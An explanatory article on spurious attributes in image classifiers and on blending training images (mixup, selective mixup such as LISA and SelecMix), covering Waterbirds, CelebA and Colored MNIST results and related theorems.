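# Mixing training images with counter-examples to reduce reliance on spurious attributes

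## What is a spurious attribute, and what does blending two images do?

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that learns to sort pictures into classes from examples that people have labelled. Training favours any feature that predicts the label, even one unrelated to the label's meaning. A *spurious attribute* is a feature that is correlated with a class in the training data but does not define it, such as the water behind a duck. One group of methods for reducing reliance on such attributes blends ordinary training images with the rare ones in which the attribute points to the wrong class.

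The standard illustration is Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures from Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues' *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They made it by cutting birds out of one photo collection and pasting them onto backgrounds from another. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear against an ocean or a lake, and 95% of the landbirds appear against a forest.

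Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average error over the training set. On Waterbirds, a rule that used only the background would label 4,555 of the 4,795 training images correctly (95%). In experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, a standard network behaved much like that rule after one pass through the data. It classified 93.8% of test images correctly on average, but only 6.7% for the combination of bird and background it handled worst. Training to convergence raised these figures to 97.3% and 60.0%.

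Why does the background come first? Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, trained a network on Waterbirds and every few passes recorded its output for landbirds on land in three versions: the whole picture, the bird alone and the background alone. The output for the background settled much sooner than the output for the bird. They also proved a theorem about when to expect this. Let p be the share of training images in which bird and background agree, and let βs and βc be the strength of the background and of the bird as signals. The condition is

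βs(2p − 1) > βc.

If this condition holds, then for a period at the start of training the network's expected output leans towards the wrong class on every image where bird and background disagree, and towards the right class on all others. At p = 0.95 the factor 2p − 1 is 0.9, so a background slightly more than 1.11 times as strong as the bird is enough. At p = 0.5 the factor is zero, so no background is strong enough. The proof concerns an idealised network and treats the two strengths as unknown quantities, so it explains the direction of the effect better than its size.

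*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) gives a harsher result for another toy problem, in which the true label depends on a combination of inputs and a shortcut usually matches it. As the number of input dimensions grows, accuracy tends to 1 on data where the shortcut works and to 0 where it fails. This is an extreme case because the share of data on which the shortcut fails also tends to 0.

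A spurious attribute does harm only when it is easier to learn than the class. Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Learning from Failure* with handwritten digits, coloured so that 99% of the images of each digit had that digit's own colour. A network trained to name the digit reached 50.3% accuracy on test images where colour and digit were unrelated, compared with 96.4% for one trained on data without the correlation. A network trained to name the colour instead, with the digit as the misleading cue, reached 99.97%.

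AI safety researchers study a closely related failure called goal misgeneralisation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an agent that learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) relies on having some training situations where the intended goal and its stand-in call for different behaviour, and where the reward is trustworthy. It notes that work on spurious correlations makes the same kind of assumption.

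### Why a few counter-examples teach so little

A *bias-aligned example* is a training image in which the spurious attribute points to the correct class, such as a waterbird on water. A *counter-example* is one in which it points to the wrong class, such as a waterbird in a forest. Researchers mostly call the latter a "bias-conflicting example". Nam and colleagues define both by whether a rule that uses only the spurious attribute would classify the image correctly.

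The benchmarks in this field usually contain between 0.5% and 5% counter-examples, so counter-examples add little to the average loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce. If a network is perfect on bias-aligned images but puts 95% of its confidence in the wrong class on every counter-example, its loss is about 3 on each counter-example. Its average loss is 0.015 when counter-examples make up 0.5% of the data. At 5% it is 0.15, which is still small but pushes the network to change ten times as strongly. Ordinary training is also less accurate when counter-examples are rarer. On coloured digits, Nam and colleagues measured 77.6% accuracy with 5% counter-examples, 62.3% with 2%, 50.3% with 1% and 35.3% with 0.5%.

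The remaining pressure to learn the object comes late in training, when a large network can memorise the remaining counter-examples instead. In the same experiments, the loss on counter-examples first rose, and began to fall only once the loss on bias-aligned images was near zero. Morerio, Ragonesi and Murino (2024), in *Model Debiasing by Learnable Data Augmentation*, describe ordinary training as underfitting the rare images, which is true only of the early phase. By the end of training on Waterbirds, the network of Sagawa and colleagues classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, but still misclassified 40% of the test group where it did worst.

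If memorising is the problem, showing the same few counter-examples more often should help less than having more of them. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation*, tested this on coloured digits. One setup filled half of every training batch with counter-examples from the small pool in the 1% version of the dataset. Another drew on the larger pool in the 5% version but put only about two counter-examples in each batch of 256. The second setup did better, scoring 78.0% against 67.2%. On small photographs of objects the gap was narrower, 36.7% to 33.1%. The digit result rests on three runs that differed a good deal, but the larger pool did better on both datasets, which gave later researchers a reason to manufacture counter-examples.

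### The datasets and the two accuracy measures

Five datasets recur in this literature. The sizes below come from Lee and colleagues for the first three and from *Mind the GAP* (2024) for Waterbirds and CelebA. *Mind the GAP* lists every combination of class and attribute.

| Dataset | Class | Spurious attribute | Training images | Counter-examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | handwritten digit, 0 to 9 | colour of the digit | 55,000 | 249, 491, 986 or 2,449 |
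| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | one of ten objects | type of image damage | about 45,000 | 228, 442, 887 or 2,242 |
| BFFHQ | young or old face | gender | 19,200 | 96 |
| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | background | 4,795 | 240 |
| CelebA | blond hair or not | gender | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men |

Colored MNIST and Corrupted CIFAR-10 are artificial, and each comes in four versions, with roughly 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 5% counter-examples. In Corrupted CIFAR-10, each kind of object has its own kind of damage, so most dogs, for instance, are blurred. Other papers build these two datasets with slightly different sizes and types of damage, so it is safer to compare methods within a paper than across papers. BFFHQ contains real photographs chosen so that nearly all the women are between 10 and 29 and nearly all the men are between 40 and 59. Its 96 counter-examples are young men and older women.

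CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, fits these terms less neatly because the correlation between gender and hair color is one-sided. Being a man predicts dark hair very well, since only 2% of the men are blond, but being a woman does not predict blond hair, since dark-haired women outnumber blonde women three to one. Models trained in the ordinary way tend to perform poorly on blond men, who make up under 1% of the images.

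*Unbiased accuracy* is accuracy on a test set in which the spurious attribute does not predict the class. Nam and colleagues build such a set by including every combination of class and attribute equally often. With ten digits and ten colours, a network that used only colour would score 10%. With two classes, a network that used only the spurious attribute would score 50%, which makes it look better than it is. Lee and colleagues therefore removed the bias-aligned images from the BFFHQ test set, and BFFHQ scores in this literature are usually accuracy on counter-examples only.

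*Worst-group accuracy* is the accuracy on whichever combination of class and attribute the model handles worst:

worst-group accuracy = the minimum, over all classes y and attributes a, of P(correct | y, a).

Worst-group accuracy is the usual measure for Waterbirds and CelebA, which each have four combinations of class and spurious attribute. It can reveal failures that average accuracy hides. In experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, ordinary training on CelebA reached 94.8% accuracy on average but 41.1% on the worst group. The measure is also noisy. The CelebA test set has 180 blond men, so one photograph changes that group's accuracy by more than half a percentage point, and small differences between methods there mean little.

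### Blending two images

*Mixup* is training on weighted averages of two images, usually with their labels averaged in the same proportion. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, introduced it in a paper posted in October 2017 and presented at the ICLR conference in 2018. Write x₁ and x₂ for two images, as grids of pixel values, and y₁ and y₂ for their labels, each a list with a 1 in the place of the right class and 0 everywhere else. The blend is

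x̃ = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂

ỹ = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂

where the *mixing weight* λ, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of the first image. The computer draws λ at random during training, from a distribution that one setting controls. At one value of the setting every λ is equally likely; as the setting approaches zero, λ falls ever closer to 0 or 1 and the method turns back into ordinary training.

Zhang and colleagues designed mixup to make networks memorise less and to make their predictions change smoothly between one training image and the next, not to address spurious attributes. They found, for example, that mixup cut the error of one network on the CIFAR-10 object photographs from 5.6% to 4.2%. They also reported that blending only images with the same label did not bring these gains. For spurious attributes, however, pairs with the same label matter a great deal, as a worked example shows.

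*SelecMix* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2022) uses a version of Colored MNIST in which most images of 0 are red. Suppose that most images of 1 are blue, the digits are on a black background, and each pixel has red, green and blue values, in that order, from 0 to 1.

When we blend a red 0, which is bias-aligned, with a blue 0, which is a counter-example, using a weight of λ = 0.7 on the red one, the pixels where the two strokes overlap become a reddish purple, (0.7, 0, 0.3). Pixels with only the red stroke become a dimmer red, (0.7, 0, 0), and pixels with only the blue stroke become a faint blue, (0, 0, 0.3). The outline is slightly doubled but still plainly a 0. Blending changes the colour but not the label, because 70% of "0" plus 30% of "0" is "0".

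Suppose the same red 0 is blended with a red 1, again at λ = 0.7. Both digits stay red, with the 0 at 70% brightness, the 1 at 30%, and full brightness where they overlap. The label becomes 70% "0" and 30% "1", which is a *soft label*, one that divides its weight between classes. This time, blending changes the label but not the colour. Whether the overlapping outlines harm what the network learns about shape is a separate question.

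Both blends penalise a network that relies on colour. If such a network divides its confidence between 0 and 1 according to the shares of red and blue, it gives "0" a probability of 0.7 on the purple 0, for a loss of 0.36. A network that recognised the ring could have a loss close to zero. If the colour-based network is 99% sure of "0" on the red 0 crossed by a red 1, its loss is 1.39. A network that matched the soft label exactly would have a loss of 0.61, the lowest possible for that label.

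The effect of blending also depends on the weights. If the weights in the pair of zeros are reversed, so that the blue one has 0.7, the strokes overlap in a bluish purple. The colour-bound network now gives "0" a probability of only 0.3, and its loss rises from 0.36 to 1.20. The blend is now a new counter-example, whereas with the red image dominant it was a weakened bias-aligned example. Hwang and colleagues build on the observation that a pair with the same label but different colours, or the same colour but different labels, contains at least one counter-example, and that the blend acts as another as long as that image has the larger weight.

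Blending can produce many training images from a few counter-examples, and it needs no image generator. The 0.5% version of Colored MNIST has 249 counter-examples, each of which can be paired with some 5,500 bias-aligned images of the same digit, giving well over a million pairs even with λ fixed. *BiasEdit* (2026) lists mixup among the ways of making counter-examples when giving extra weight to the few real ones risks overfitting, though its own method edits images so that the results look realistic. The blends are less varied than a million new counter-examples would be, because at a weight of 0.7 the blue 0 keeps its own strokes in every blend and only the fainter digit showing through changes.

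## Does blending random pairs of images reduce reliance on a spurious attribute?

Blending can reduce reliance on a spurious attribute only if the blends include counter-examples, and random pairing rarely includes them. If q is the share of counter-examples in the training set, the chance that a random pair contains none is (1 − q)². This is about 99% at q = 0.5%, 98% at q = 1%, and 90% at q = 5%.

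*Plain mixup*, meaning mixup on pairs drawn at random, spreads the counter-examples more widely. At q = 1%, about 2% of the blends contain one. But in half of those blends the other image has the larger weight, so the dominant image is a counter-example in only 1% of all blends, the same rate as in ordinary training.

The other 98% of the blends reinforce the link between colour and label. Blending a red 0 with a blue 1, both bias-aligned, at λ = 0.7 gives a label that is 70% "0" and 30% "1", and a colour that is 70% red and 30% blue. Colour predicts this soft label just as well as it predicted the original labels, and the same holds at every value of λ. In a dataset with ten classes, about nine in ten random pairs combine two different classes, so most of the blends are like this one.

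### Plain mixup on biased benchmarks

Hwang and colleagues measured the effect in 2022 as a comparison for their own method of choosing pairs. They trained networks with and without plain mixup, drawing λ uniformly between 0 and 1. They also added mixup to Learning from Failure (LfF), the debiasing method of Nam and colleagues. LfF trains an *auxiliary model*, a second network meant to rely on the spurious attribute, and gives extra weight to images on which that model performs much worse than the main network. The table shows accuracy in percent, on unbiased test sets for the first two datasets and on counter-examples alone for BFFHQ.

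| Dataset | Counter-examples | Ordinary training | Ordinary + mixup | LfF | LfF + mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 0.5% | 35.7 | 36.9 | 63.9 | 44.3 |
| Colored MNIST | 1% | 50.5 | 46.2 | 78.6 | 58.2 |
| Colored MNIST | 2% | 65.4 | 59.4 | 85.0 | 72.4 |
| Colored MNIST | 5% | 82.1 | 76.3 | 89.4 | 85.3 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.5% | 23.3 | 23.5 | 29.4 | 22.7 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 1% | 26.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 | 26.3 |
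| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 2% | 31.0 | 31.9 | 40.7 | 32.7 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 5% | 42.0 | 43.4 | 51.0 | 45.2 |
| BFFHQ | 0.5% | 56.2 | 52.8 | 65.6 | 57.5 |

On Colored MNIST, adding mixup to ordinary training lowered accuracy by 4 to 6 points at 1%, 2% and 5%, more than the spread across the five runs in each case. Accuracy rose slightly at 0.5%, but by less than the spread. On BFFHQ, accuracy fell by 3.4 points, also well outside the spread, though over only three runs. The timing of the measurement cannot explain the drops, because Hwang and colleagues recorded the best test accuracy each run reached at any point in training.

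They also scored some of the networks on counter-examples alone. On Colored MNIST, accuracy fell from 44.1% to 38.8% with 1% counter-examples in training, and from 59.3% to 51.9% with 2%. These drops are slightly larger than those on the whole test set, which is consistent with the networks relying more on colour rather than becoming worse at everything.

On Corrupted CIFAR-10, adding mixup to ordinary training made little difference to accuracy, changing it by between −0.6 and +1.4 points. This may be partly because two colours average into a mixture with readable proportions, whereas a blurred picture averaged with a noisy one just shows both kinds of damage. That can't be the whole explanation, because gender in BFFHQ doesn't average neatly either, and accuracy still fell there.

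The combination with LfF did much worse. On Colored MNIST, adding mixup lowered accuracy by about 20 points when counter-examples made up 0.5% or 1% of the data, and by 4 points at 5%. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, it left LfF within about three points of ordinary training at every share of counter-examples, which removed most of LfF's benefit. Hwang and colleagues give no reason for this. When they combined their own method with LfF, they added the error on the blends, at a tenth of its full weight, to LfF's weighted error on the original images. If they added plain mixup in the same way, the blends came from unweighted data with hardly any counter-examples, which probably worked against LfF's extra weights.

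Researchers still use mixup as a point of comparison. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) includes a baseline that combines mixup, random colour changes and CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one image into another. The baseline is meant to test whether stronger general-purpose augmentation is enough to deal with spurious correlations. Because it uses all three methods at once, it cannot isolate the effect of mixup.

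### Why soft labels favour the feature that varies least

The example of the red 0 and the blue 1 suggests why mixup might fail to help, but it doesn't explain why mixup would make things worse, since colour already predicted the labels of bias-aligned images before any blending. Chidambaram and Ge (2024) offer an explanation in *For Better or For Worse?*, where they prove that mixup can make a model drop a good feature in favour of one that varies less.

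Chidambaram and Ge study a linear model with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. The model multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total, called the score, into a probability. They divide the pixels into two sets. The *low-variance feature* looks nearly the same in every image of a class, like a fixed background. The *high-variance feature* changes from image to image, like the object in front.

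The theorem rests on two assumptions. The low-variance pixels must differ between the classes on average, so that they are of some use for prediction. The high-variance pixels, multiplied by the label so that the two classes line up, must vary by at least some fixed amount in every direction. Write x_L for the low-variance pixels, and w_L and w_H for the weights that the model gives to the two sets. Then for every model that minimises the mixup loss,

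‖w_H‖ → 0 as the variance of y·x_L → 0.

The more uniform the background is within each class, the less the model uses the object, until it uses the background alone. Neither assumption limits how well the object separates the classes, so this happens even when the object predicts the class better than the background does. It also happens with any method of drawing λ that treats the two images alike and actually blends them.

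For ordinary training, Chidambaram and Ge proved nearly the opposite, but under a different assumption. Suppose that for any direction in the background pixels there is a direction in the object pixels that separates the classes by a wider margin on practically every image. Then ordinary training with *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights, puts at least half of the squared weight on the object:

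‖w_H‖² ≥ ½‖w‖².

The same holds without weight decay if a linear model can separate the classes, but only for the solution that training approaches in the long run.

A single pixel shows where the difference comes from. Suppose that this pixel is +0.1 in every image of class +1 and −0.1 in every image of class −1. In a blend of 70% of a class +1 image and 30% of a class −1 image, its value is

0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × (−0.1) = 0.04.

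For any λ, the value is 0.1 × (2λ − 1), so the pixel reveals the exact mixing weight. For example, in a blend of any two images from opposite classes, a value of 0.04 means a 70/30 mix.

The object's pixels do not fit the soft labels as well as the pixel does. Suppose a weighted sum of them is +1 or +3 for images of class +1, depending on how clearly the object shows, and −1 or −3 for class −1. This sum separates the classes perfectly, with at least ten times the pixel's margin. When the images are blended 70/30 as before, the four possible pairs give sums of −0.2, 0.4, 1.2 and 1.8, although all four blends have the same soft label. The first sum even has the wrong sign. If the four pairs are equally common, no multiple of this sum can bring the average loss on these blends below about 0.65, whereas a multiple of the pixel can bring it down to 0.61, the lowest possible value for a 70/30 label.

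On unblended images, a penalty on large weights favours the object instead. To produce a score of 1, the model needs a weight of 10 on the pixel but at most 1 on the object's sum.

Mixup's soft labels give the model a target score. With a full label, a higher score for the right class always lowers the loss, so it does no harm if the object scores 1 in one image and 3 in another. With a 70/30 label, the best score is log(0.7/0.3), about 0.85, and the loss rises on either side of it. Any variation in score among blends with the same label and the same λ therefore adds to the loss. The proof puts a lower limit on this added loss for any model that gives real weight to the object, and shows that a model using only the background can avoid nearly all of it.

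Chidambaram and Ge prove the same result for *label smoothing*, which shifts a little of each label's weight to the other classes and leaves the images unchanged. This suggests that the soft labels cause the result more than the averaging of pixels does.

The effect of mixup also depends on how training measures error. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) proves that for linear models with squared error, mixup and ordinary training have the same solution. This fits the explanation above, because squared error already sets a target for every image, so ordinary training also penalises variation and soft labels add nothing. If training also adds random noise to the pixel values, adding mixup has the same effect as raising the noise level. Such noise acts like weight decay in this kind of model, so mixup would then, if anything, push the solution away from a faint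 pixel. Image classifiers mostly use the logarithmic loss in Chidambaram and Ge's theorem, for which mixup and ordinary training give different results.

For neural networks, Chidambaram and Ge have a weaker result. It covers any number of classes and any model that outputs probabilities:

mixup loss ≥ lowest possible loss + C × V.

Here C is a positive constant, and V is the average variance of the model's output among blends that share the same two labels and the same λ. A network whose output varies a lot between such blends cannot reach a low mixup loss. But the bound does not rule out a network that recognises both objects in a blend and works out their proportions, and it does not predict which solution training will find.

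The theorem gives a plausible mechanism for the drops in accuracy on the benchmarks, but it does not predict their size. It covers the limit of zero variance, while real datasets contain some counter-examples, which give the spurious attribute its variance. If colour takes the values +1 and −1 and points to the wrong class in a share q of the images, the variance of colour times label is 4q(1 − q). That is 0.02 at q = 0.5%, 0.04 at 1% and 0.19 at 5%. On its own, the theorem would therefore suggest that mixup does the most harm where counter-examples are rarest. But in Hwang and colleagues' results on Colored MNIST, accuracy fell most at 2% and 5% and did not fall at all at 0.5%. A likely reason is that at 0.5% ordinary training had already produced a network that relied heavily on colour, so mixup could do little further harm.

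### Two experiments without any counter-examples

Chidambaram and Ge tested their theory on data in which the spurious attribute predicts the class in every training image. They first reduced CIFAR-10 to airplanes and automobiles, with 10,000 training and 2,000 test images. In each training image, they overwrote the red value of the top left pixel, one of the image's 3,072 numbers, with −0.1 for airplanes and +0.1 for automobiles. They left the test images unchanged, so a model that used only this pixel would do badly on them. They repeated the experiment with apples and aquarium fish from CIFAR-100, using 1,000 training and 200 test images. Values as small as 0.00001 led to the same outcome.

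Chidambaram and Ge trained linear models with 20 settings each of mixup, label smoothing and weight decay, and ran each setting five times. The mixup setting ranged from 0 (no blending) to 8, where λ mostly lies between 0.3 and 0.7. Label smoothing ranged from 0 to 0.75, and weight decay from 0 to 0.1. Test error was high at every setting of mixup and label smoothing, and clearly lower at every setting of weight decay above zero. They also compared the weight on the altered pixel with the weights on the other pixels, and confirmed that the mixup models depended on the altered one.

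The second experiment uses a more natural attribute and a small neural network with one hidden layer of 2,048 units. Chidambaram and Ge gave each class of handwritten digit in MNIST its own background colour. The ten colours are so faint that they are hard to tell apart by eye, with no colour value above 16 out of a possible 255. In the test set they shuffled the colours among the digits, so that a network relying on the background would get the digits wrong. Across the same range of settings as before, Mixup and label smoothing again failed throughout, and weight decay again worked at every setting above zero.

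These experiments show that weight decay helped and mixup did not, but they do not show that mixup left a model worse off than ordinary training would have. The range of mixup settings includes zero, which is ordinary training without weight decay, and that failed too. The benchmark table above is the evidence for that comparison. Chidambaram and Ge also do not report results for mixup and weight decay together, although the two are often combined in practice.

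The experiments also don't show that weight decay is a general remedy. It succeeded because the spurious attribute was faint and the object was not. Chidambaram and Ge note that mixup would also fail with strong background colours, but that weight decay needs faint ones to succeed. The forest behind a landbird, for example, is not faint. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* studies a toy problem in which the spurious feature competes with the true one during ordinary training and eventually suppresses it.

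If background and digit agree in every training image, no method can learn from the images and labels alone which of them defines the class. Weight decay led to the right answer because it biases training toward strong features, and the digit happened to be the strong one.

### Why other proofs find that mixup helps

Two earlier papers proved that mixup makes networks learn features that ordinary training misses. If the object is one of those features, mixup seems well suited to debiasing.

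*The Benefits of Mixup for Feature Learning* (Zou, Cao and colleagues, 2023) studies artificial images made up of patches, one of which contains a feature that identifies the class. This is the class's *common feature* in most images and a *rare feature* in a small share ρ of them. For example, most cows might be brown and a few black. The other patches contain random noise, and some also contain faint traces of the common features, which may belong to the wrong class.

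Ordinary training learns the common features first. The network then still has to fit the few images with a rare feature, and the quickest way is to memorise the noise in each of them. Under the paper's assumptions, a training set of 10,000 images has about 10 with a rare feature, and the response to the noise in those images grows roughly ten times as fast as the response to the rare feature (ignoring constants and logarithmic factors). New images contain different noise, so what the network memorised doesn't help it classify them. The faint traces then mislead it on nearly half of the images with a rare feature, and its error rate never falls below ρ/2.01.

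With mixup, some blends combine a brown cow with a black one. Both features can then appear in the same patch, so a training step that strengthens the network's response to brown cows also slightly strengthens its response to black ones. Zou and colleagues proved that this is enough for the rare feature to outweigh the faint traces, so the error falls almost to zero at some point in training.

In their analysis, this benefit comes early in training, which suggests switching mixup off partway. They tried this on CIFAR-10 photographs, which have no planted spurious attribute. With no other augmentation, a network that stopped using mixup after 125 of 200 passes did substantially better than one that used it throughout. They also found that images and labels don't need the same mixing weight. For example, a fixed weight of 0.7 for the images and 0.8 for the labels still did much better than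 ordinary training. So the close match between the two weights, which makes the spurious attribute so useful in the pixel example, does not seem necessary for mixup's general benefits.

*Provably Learning Diverse Features in Multi-View Data with Midpoint Mixup* (Chidambaram, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses data in which each class has two features, either of which is enough to identify it. A feature counts as learned if the network still classifies images correctly when the other feature is blanked out. Ordinary training learned exactly one feature for nearly every class. The network learned whichever feature started slightly ahead faster, and once it could classify the training images using that feature, little error remained to drive learning of the other. Mixup with λ fixed at one half learned both features for every class.

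They backed this up with an experiment that is the best evidence for using plain mixup against a spurious feature. They attached a second image to every training image as extra colour channels. For each class, the second image always came from the same other class, so a network could identify the class from either image. The second image was blank in the test set. The table gives the test error in percent, averaged over five runs.

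| Training method | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 16.6 | 27.8 | 69.3 |
| Mixup, λ fixed at 0.5 | 14.8 | 22.3 | 53.6 |
| Mixup, λ drawn evenly from 0 to 1 | 9.7 | 18.5 | 53.4 |

Plain mixup lowered the error by 7 to 16 points on data where every training image had a spurious feature. How is this consistent with a theorem under which mixup discards the object?

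Chidambaram and colleagues made the strengths of the two features depend on each other. In their simplest model, if one feature has strength β, somewhere between 0.1 and 0.9, the other has strength 1 − β. The output of a network that uses only one feature changes with β, but a network that uses both equally always gets β + (1 − β) = 1, so learning both features reduces the variance. The experiment has the same structure, because during training the true image was multiplied by a random number γ and the attached image by 1 − γ. Chidambaram and Ge later interpreted the result as showing that a network trained with mixup can learn several features when doing so makes its predictions vary less.

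The cow example fits the same pattern. In the model of Zou and colleagues, the rare feature and the common feature are each identical in every image that contains them, and only the noise varies. A preference for low variance therefore favours learning the rare feature over memorising noise.

An object and its background are usually not related in either of these ways. A bird's shape changes with its pose and its distance from the camera, and a more prominent lake does not mean a fainter duck. Counter-examples also differ from images with a rare feature. A black cow only lacks the usual brown, whereas a waterbird in a forest appears with a full-strength cue for the wrong class. In the experiment with attached images, the spurious feature was likewise missing at test time, so it never pointed to a wrong answer.

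Chidambaram and colleagues first tried attaching a fixed artificial pattern for each class instead of a second photograph, but abandoned that trial. Such a pattern is closer to a spurious attribute that never varies. Training error went to zero immediately, and test errors were close to those of random guessing, so they could not usefully compare the methods.

Newer theory further weakens the case for mixup. *Towards Understanding Why Data Augmentation Improves Generalization* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2025) again gives each class two features, but lets their strengths vary separately. Most images contain both features and a few contain only one. Ordinary training learns one feature per class, so it fails on about half of the single-feature images. Li and colleagues proved that mixup makes the network respond more strongly to the features it has learned, which helps on noisy images, but that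 it has the same accuracy as ordinary training on images without extra noise. Removing part of the image, for instance by cropping it or masking a square, works better because it turns some two-feature images into one-feature images, so the network has to learn both features.

This does not contradict the earlier proof for λ = 0.5. The strengths of the two features no longer add up to a constant, so using both does not cancel the variation. Li and colleagues also assume that one image clearly dominates each blend, which excludes λ = 0.5.

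Their experiments used standard photographs without planted spurious attributes. On CIFAR-100, one network (VGG-16) reached 63.7% accuracy with ordinary training, 67.4% with mixup, 69.3% with random cropping and 71.4% with both. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the accuracies were 50.7%, 54.9%, 56.2% and 58.9%, in the same order. Mixup improved accuracy on these datasets, where training and test images come from the same source. But in the model of Li and colleagues, if a network had learned to recognise waterbirds only by the water, blending random pairs would not have taught it to recognise a duck on a lawn.

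## Which images should be blended, in what proportion, and with which label?

Random pairing fails because so few of the blends contain a counter-example. *Selective mixup* blends only pairs that meet a rule, and a well-chosen rule puts a counter-example into every blend. To see how, suppose for now that someone has labelled the spurious attribute of every training image. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation*, give these counts for the Waterbirds training set:

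| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| **Landbird** | 3,498 bias-aligned | 184 counter-examples |
| **Waterbird** | 56 counter-examples | 1,057 bias-aligned |

Each row and each column holds one group of bias-aligned images and one group of counter-examples. Two images that differ only in background come from the same row, and two that differ only in class come from the same column, so either pair contains exactly one counter-example. Two images that differ in both class and background are either both bias-aligned or both counter-examples.

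Hwang and colleagues call two images a *contradicting pair* if they share a class or an attribute, but not both. Waterbirds has about 11.5 million possible pairs, and 1.1 million of them (9.5%) are contradicting.

With ten digits and ten colours, both images in a contradicting pair can be counter-examples. If 0 is usually red, a blue 0 and a green 0 form such a pair, and so do a red 1 and a red 2. Two bias-aligned images cannot form a contradicting pair, because they share a colour exactly when they share a digit.

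This reasoning assumes that each attribute is common in only one class. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues, 2026) states the condition that an attribute found in most images of one class must appear in only a minority of the images of any other class. The paper uses pairs of images with different classes and the same attribute to learn a transformation that pushes the two images' features apart, without blending the images.

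CelebA does not meet the condition because women are the majority in both classes. A blonde woman and a dark-haired woman therefore count as a contradicting pair, although neither belongs to the rare group, blond men. The rules still balance the data somewhat, but they do not guarantee that every blend includes a rare image.

### LISA: both rules, with soft labels

Yao and colleagues built a method on these two rules and called it LISA, for "Learning Invariant Predictors with Selective Augmentation". One training step goes as follows:

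1. Draw a mixing weight λ from a bell-shaped distribution centred on one half, known as Beta(2, 2).
2. Draw a batch of training images.
3. Pick a rule for the whole batch: same class and different attribute with probability p, or different class and same attribute with probability 1 − p.
4. Give each image a random partner that meets the rule.
5. Blend the images and their labels using λ, and train on the blends in place of the originals.

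Since λ is equally likely to give more weight to either image, the soft labels of same-background blends on land average half landbird and half waterbird, so the background does not predict the class.

Yao and colleagues choose p by cross-validation, trying several values on held-out data. They found 0.5 worked well for Waterbirds, CelebA and a two-class version of Colored MNIST. They expect same-attribute pairs to help more when attribute and class are strongly correlated, and same-class pairs to help more when the attribute has many values. These two guidelines can conflict. In CivilComments, a set of online comments that mention any of eight demographic identities, the correlation is as strong as in Waterbirds by their measure, yet they used only same-class pairs.

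#### What the theorem covers

Yao and colleagues also prove that LISA beats ordinary training and plain mixup in a simple model. Each of the four groups is a Gaussian cloud of points in d dimensions. The clouds have the same shape, and the step Δ from the centre of one class to the centre of the other is the same on both backgrounds. Let Δ′ be the step between the two class averages when the backgrounds are ignored. Because the backgrounds are unevenly distributed, Δ′ mixes the difference between the birds with the difference between land and water. If Δ and Δ′ point in sufficiently different directions, which is the case when the spurious correlation is strong, then for a linear classifier fitted by squared error

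E(LISA) < min(E(ordinary), E(plain mixup)) + O((d log n)/n + d/(αn)).

Here E is the worst-group error, n is the number of training images, and α is the share of images in each of the two counter-example groups. The result holds for every value of p, so it gives no reason to prefer either rule.

It is some way from real images, though. The last term becomes small only when a counter-example group has many more images than there are dimensions, and Waterbirds has 56 waterbirds on land, against many thousands of pixel values per picture. The theorem also needs classes that overlap heavily. Measuring both steps in standard deviations of the clouds, it requires

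‖Δ′‖² + ‖Δ′‖‖Δ‖ ≤ 4E[λ²],

where E[λ²] is the average of λ². For Beta(2, 2) the right-hand side is 1.2. If the two steps are equally long, neither can exceed 0.77, and at that distance even the best possible classifier gets about 35% of the images wrong.

#### Results on Waterbirds and CelebA

The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs. Upweighting gives small groups more weight in training. Group DRO, the method of Sagawa and colleagues, concentrates training on whichever group has the highest loss.

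| Method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.0 | 63.7 | 94.9 | 47.8 |
| Plain mixup | 81.0 | 56.2 | 95.8 | 46.4 |
| Upweighting | 95.1 | 88.0 | 92.9 | 83.3 |
| Plain mixup and upweighting | 92.1 | 85.6 | 91.5 | 88.0 |
| Group DRO | 91.8 | 90.6 | 92.1 | 87.2 |
| LISA | 91.8 | 89.2 | 92.4 | 89.3 |

Plain mixup had lower worst-group accuracy than ordinary training on both Waterbirds and CelebA, although the difference on CelebA is within the spread between runs. LISA beat ordinary training by 25 points on Waterbirds and 41 points on CelebA. Yao and colleagues also tried blending images within a single group, which leaves the link between class and background unchanged. This reached 68.0% on Waterbirds and 58.3% on CelebA, far below LISA.

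However, most of LISA's advantage disappears when it is compared with methods that use upweighting. That comparison is fairer because LISA drew a batch from every group in these experiments, so it also used the small groups more often than ordinary training does. On Waterbirds, LISA beat upweighting alone by 1.2 points, which is about the spread between runs. On CelebA, it beat plain mixup with upweighting by 1.3 points, which is only two or three photographs if the worst group is blond men.

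The CelebA result is also not about averaging pixels, because Yao and colleagues blended pixels on Waterbirds but used the rectangle-pasting CutMix on CelebA.

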